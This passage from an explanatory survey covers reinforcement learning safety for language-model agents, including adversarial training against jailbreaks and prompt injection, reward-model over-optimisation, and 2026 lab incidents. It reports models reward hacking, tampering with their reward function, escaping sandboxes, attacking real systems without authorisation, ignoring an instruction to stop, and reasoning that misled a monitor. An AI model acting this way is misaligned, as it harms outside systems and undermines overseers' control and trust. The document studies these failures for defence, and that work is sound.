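Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and defender. Compared with defenders trained against a fixed attacker, their defender was 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses two separate models and reports a defender that was more helpful and harder to attack.

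*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies joint training of an attacker and an agent to prompt injection. The agent trains against all earlier versions of the attacker, which should keep it from losing its resistance to old attacks. Attacks succeeded significantly less often against the trained agent than against the original model, and the trained agent completed more of its tasks. Robust training therefore doesn't have to make a language model less useful, although tests on a few benchmarks can miss worse performance on other tasks.

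A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks has been as poor a guide to robustness in language models as it was in Go programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences that involved retraining the model had mainly used fixed examples, so the study is a weaker test of training an attacker and defender together.

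An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also succeed against commercial models. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports prompt injection success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. Both models had been trained to prioritize a developer's instructions over text from tools.

Developers now combine this sort of training with other safeguards. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of prompt injections against its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. That November, it reported a success rate of about 1% against its Claude Opus 4.5 model for an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per scenario. The two tests differed, and both agents had protections besides their training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Anthropic called 1% a meaningful risk. If an agent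 met 50 independent attacks, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model is accurate only for answers like those people compared to train it. As the language model learns, it produces other kinds of answers and finds some that the reward model scores too highly. The score keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Offline agents similarly exploit errors in a learned dynamics model.

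Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. In one set of tests, the language model wrote $n$ answers and a smaller reward model picked the best. The true reward roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the true reward peaks when the reward model picks from about 12 answers. Picking from 1,400 would be no better than taking one at random.

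An ensemble of reward models can make the scoring pessimistic, either by using the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose five reward models score one answer 5, 5, 4.5, 5 and 0.5, and all five score a second answer 3. The first answer has the higher average, 4. Subtracting $\lambda = 0.5$ times the variance of the scores lowers it to 2.45 and leaves the second answer at 3, so the second answer ranks higher.

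Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. When the ensemble only picked among finished answers, pessimistic scoring practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved the true reward by up to 70%. With PPO, it always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for drift prevented it without reducing performance. These tests also used a large reward model in place of people.

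In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the last stage of training. But even the better ensembles left some faults, because all the members made the same mistakes. If every reward model overrates answers written as lists, for instance, the penalty has no effect.

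Later work has tried to improve the reward model itself. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models into a single network, which takes less computation to run than an ensemble. In the paper's tests, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker to find bad answers that get high scores, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data.

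New human judgements can correct errors that an ensemble shares. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly retrained the reward model on comparisons of answers from the latest version of the language model. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but so did the performance gains.

### Graders that reward cheating

Automatic graders can still be exploited. A program may pass a test suite by recognising the tests and printing the expected results, and a broken task may have no legitimate solution. Exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking.

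Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail how this affects large training runs. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned none, and it added excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Its checks were still imperfect afterwards, partly because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

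Anthropic studied the effects of such faults by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. The researchers then gave it simulated tasks in which another language model generated every tool's output. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

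This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can teach it to cause harm in pursuit of a task, which goes well beyond exploiting the loopholes it trained on. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where most environments work properly. The tests were also simulated, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating explains all misaligned behaviour.

### Agents that acted on real systems

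In 2026, agents caused harm outside the laboratory while their developers were testing or training them. In July, OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards in internal tests of their hacking ability. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

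In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents it had found involving its own models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside evaluation company's configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI disclosed a similar error in tests of its models by another company, Irregular.

Anthropic at first thought its models had simply mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation after altering the evidence in the recorded runs and restarting the models from various points. Claude Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the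 researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These findings complicate any plan to have an agent stop when it is uncertain. Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let it continue. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the preceding text, were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Disagreement between an agent and copies that lack its context might therefore serve as a warning, somewhat like disagreement in an ensemble. Anthropic made this comparison only after the incident, as part of its investigation.

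Such behaviour can be extremely rare overall but common in particular circumstances. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the original four, which involved seven runs. But in a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30% of cases. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could differ.

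### Pauses and stored web pages

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that detects attempts to escape and, in its evaluations, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

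In October, Anthropic reported further cases that it considered much less severe, including one in which a model submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. The company then restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

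*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Staff were to pause the run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI also said it was improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour.

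OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error and briefly reached the internet. A Reuters report by Singh dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September, which fits better with the timing of the pause. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning of its most advanced models on 1 October.

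OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where models in training can still practise searching, browsing and using applications. This offline world was already in use at the time of the September incident, although some press reports present it as the response. According to the announcement, the model escaped from it, and OpenAI later strengthened its boundary.

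OpenAI also had its most capable models attack the boundary. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found flaws that gave limited internet access in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI said the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Much like the early results for defended Go programs, this claim covers only the attacks that were tried. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, had found several other new vulnerabilities, according to Singh.

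The restriction has no end date. OpenAI said it would keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but did not specify them (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The policy was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training.

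### Comparison with the classic methods

Most of these responses restrict the environment and leave the policy's objective alone. The table sets them beside the methods they most resemble.

| Response | Closest classic method | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored web pages and closed sandboxes | Training in a simulator | Proof that the boundary holds |
| Classifier that blocks tool calls | Shield or learned Blocker | A reliable model of what each action will do |
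| Reward models and graders that penalise cheating | Penalty in the reward | A separate limit on harm |
| Staff who pause a run after an alert | Human overseer | Assurance that the alert comes in time |
| Models that attack the sandbox | Learned adversary | Coverage of attacks nobody has found |

Safe exploration often requires the ability to return to an earlier state. Sandboxes provide this, because engineers can replace a damaged sandbox with a saved copy, although they can't recall a message that an agent has sent to a stranger.

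An agent kept offline, like one trained in any simulator, can't learn what the simulator leaves out. An agent that has only used stored web pages gets no practice at recognising when its actions affect real people. It might learn to assume that every website is a copy, which would be dangerous given how Mythos 5 reasoned.

Penalties can also teach an agent to evade detection if it can influence the evidence against it. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent found a situation that its Blocker failed to recognise, and a language model could similarly learn to hide its intentions from a monitor. Anthropic modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. OpenAI's guidelines from September recommend that automatic graders never see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express. Monitors can still read this reasoning, but it isn't always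 reliable. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

Neither company describes a constrained MDP with a stated cost budget. Such a budget could be set for a few simple harms that software can count, such as connections to forbidden addresses. But whether submitting a form is a violation depends on what the user asked for and who receives the form. A cost signal would need a judge for such cases, and the agent could learn to exploit the judge's errors just as it exploits a reward model's.

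Safe-set methods have no obvious counterpart for language model agents, because they assume that similar states are about equally safe. In text, changing one character can turn a command that deletes a file into one that deletes a folder. A formal shield would need a model of every program and website that the agent might affect. Without such a model, engineers can block all outside connections, but they can't prove which connections would be harmless.

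Developers can offer an argument based on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which explain why a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration because each generation of models can develop new abilities that undermine evidence gathered on the previous one.
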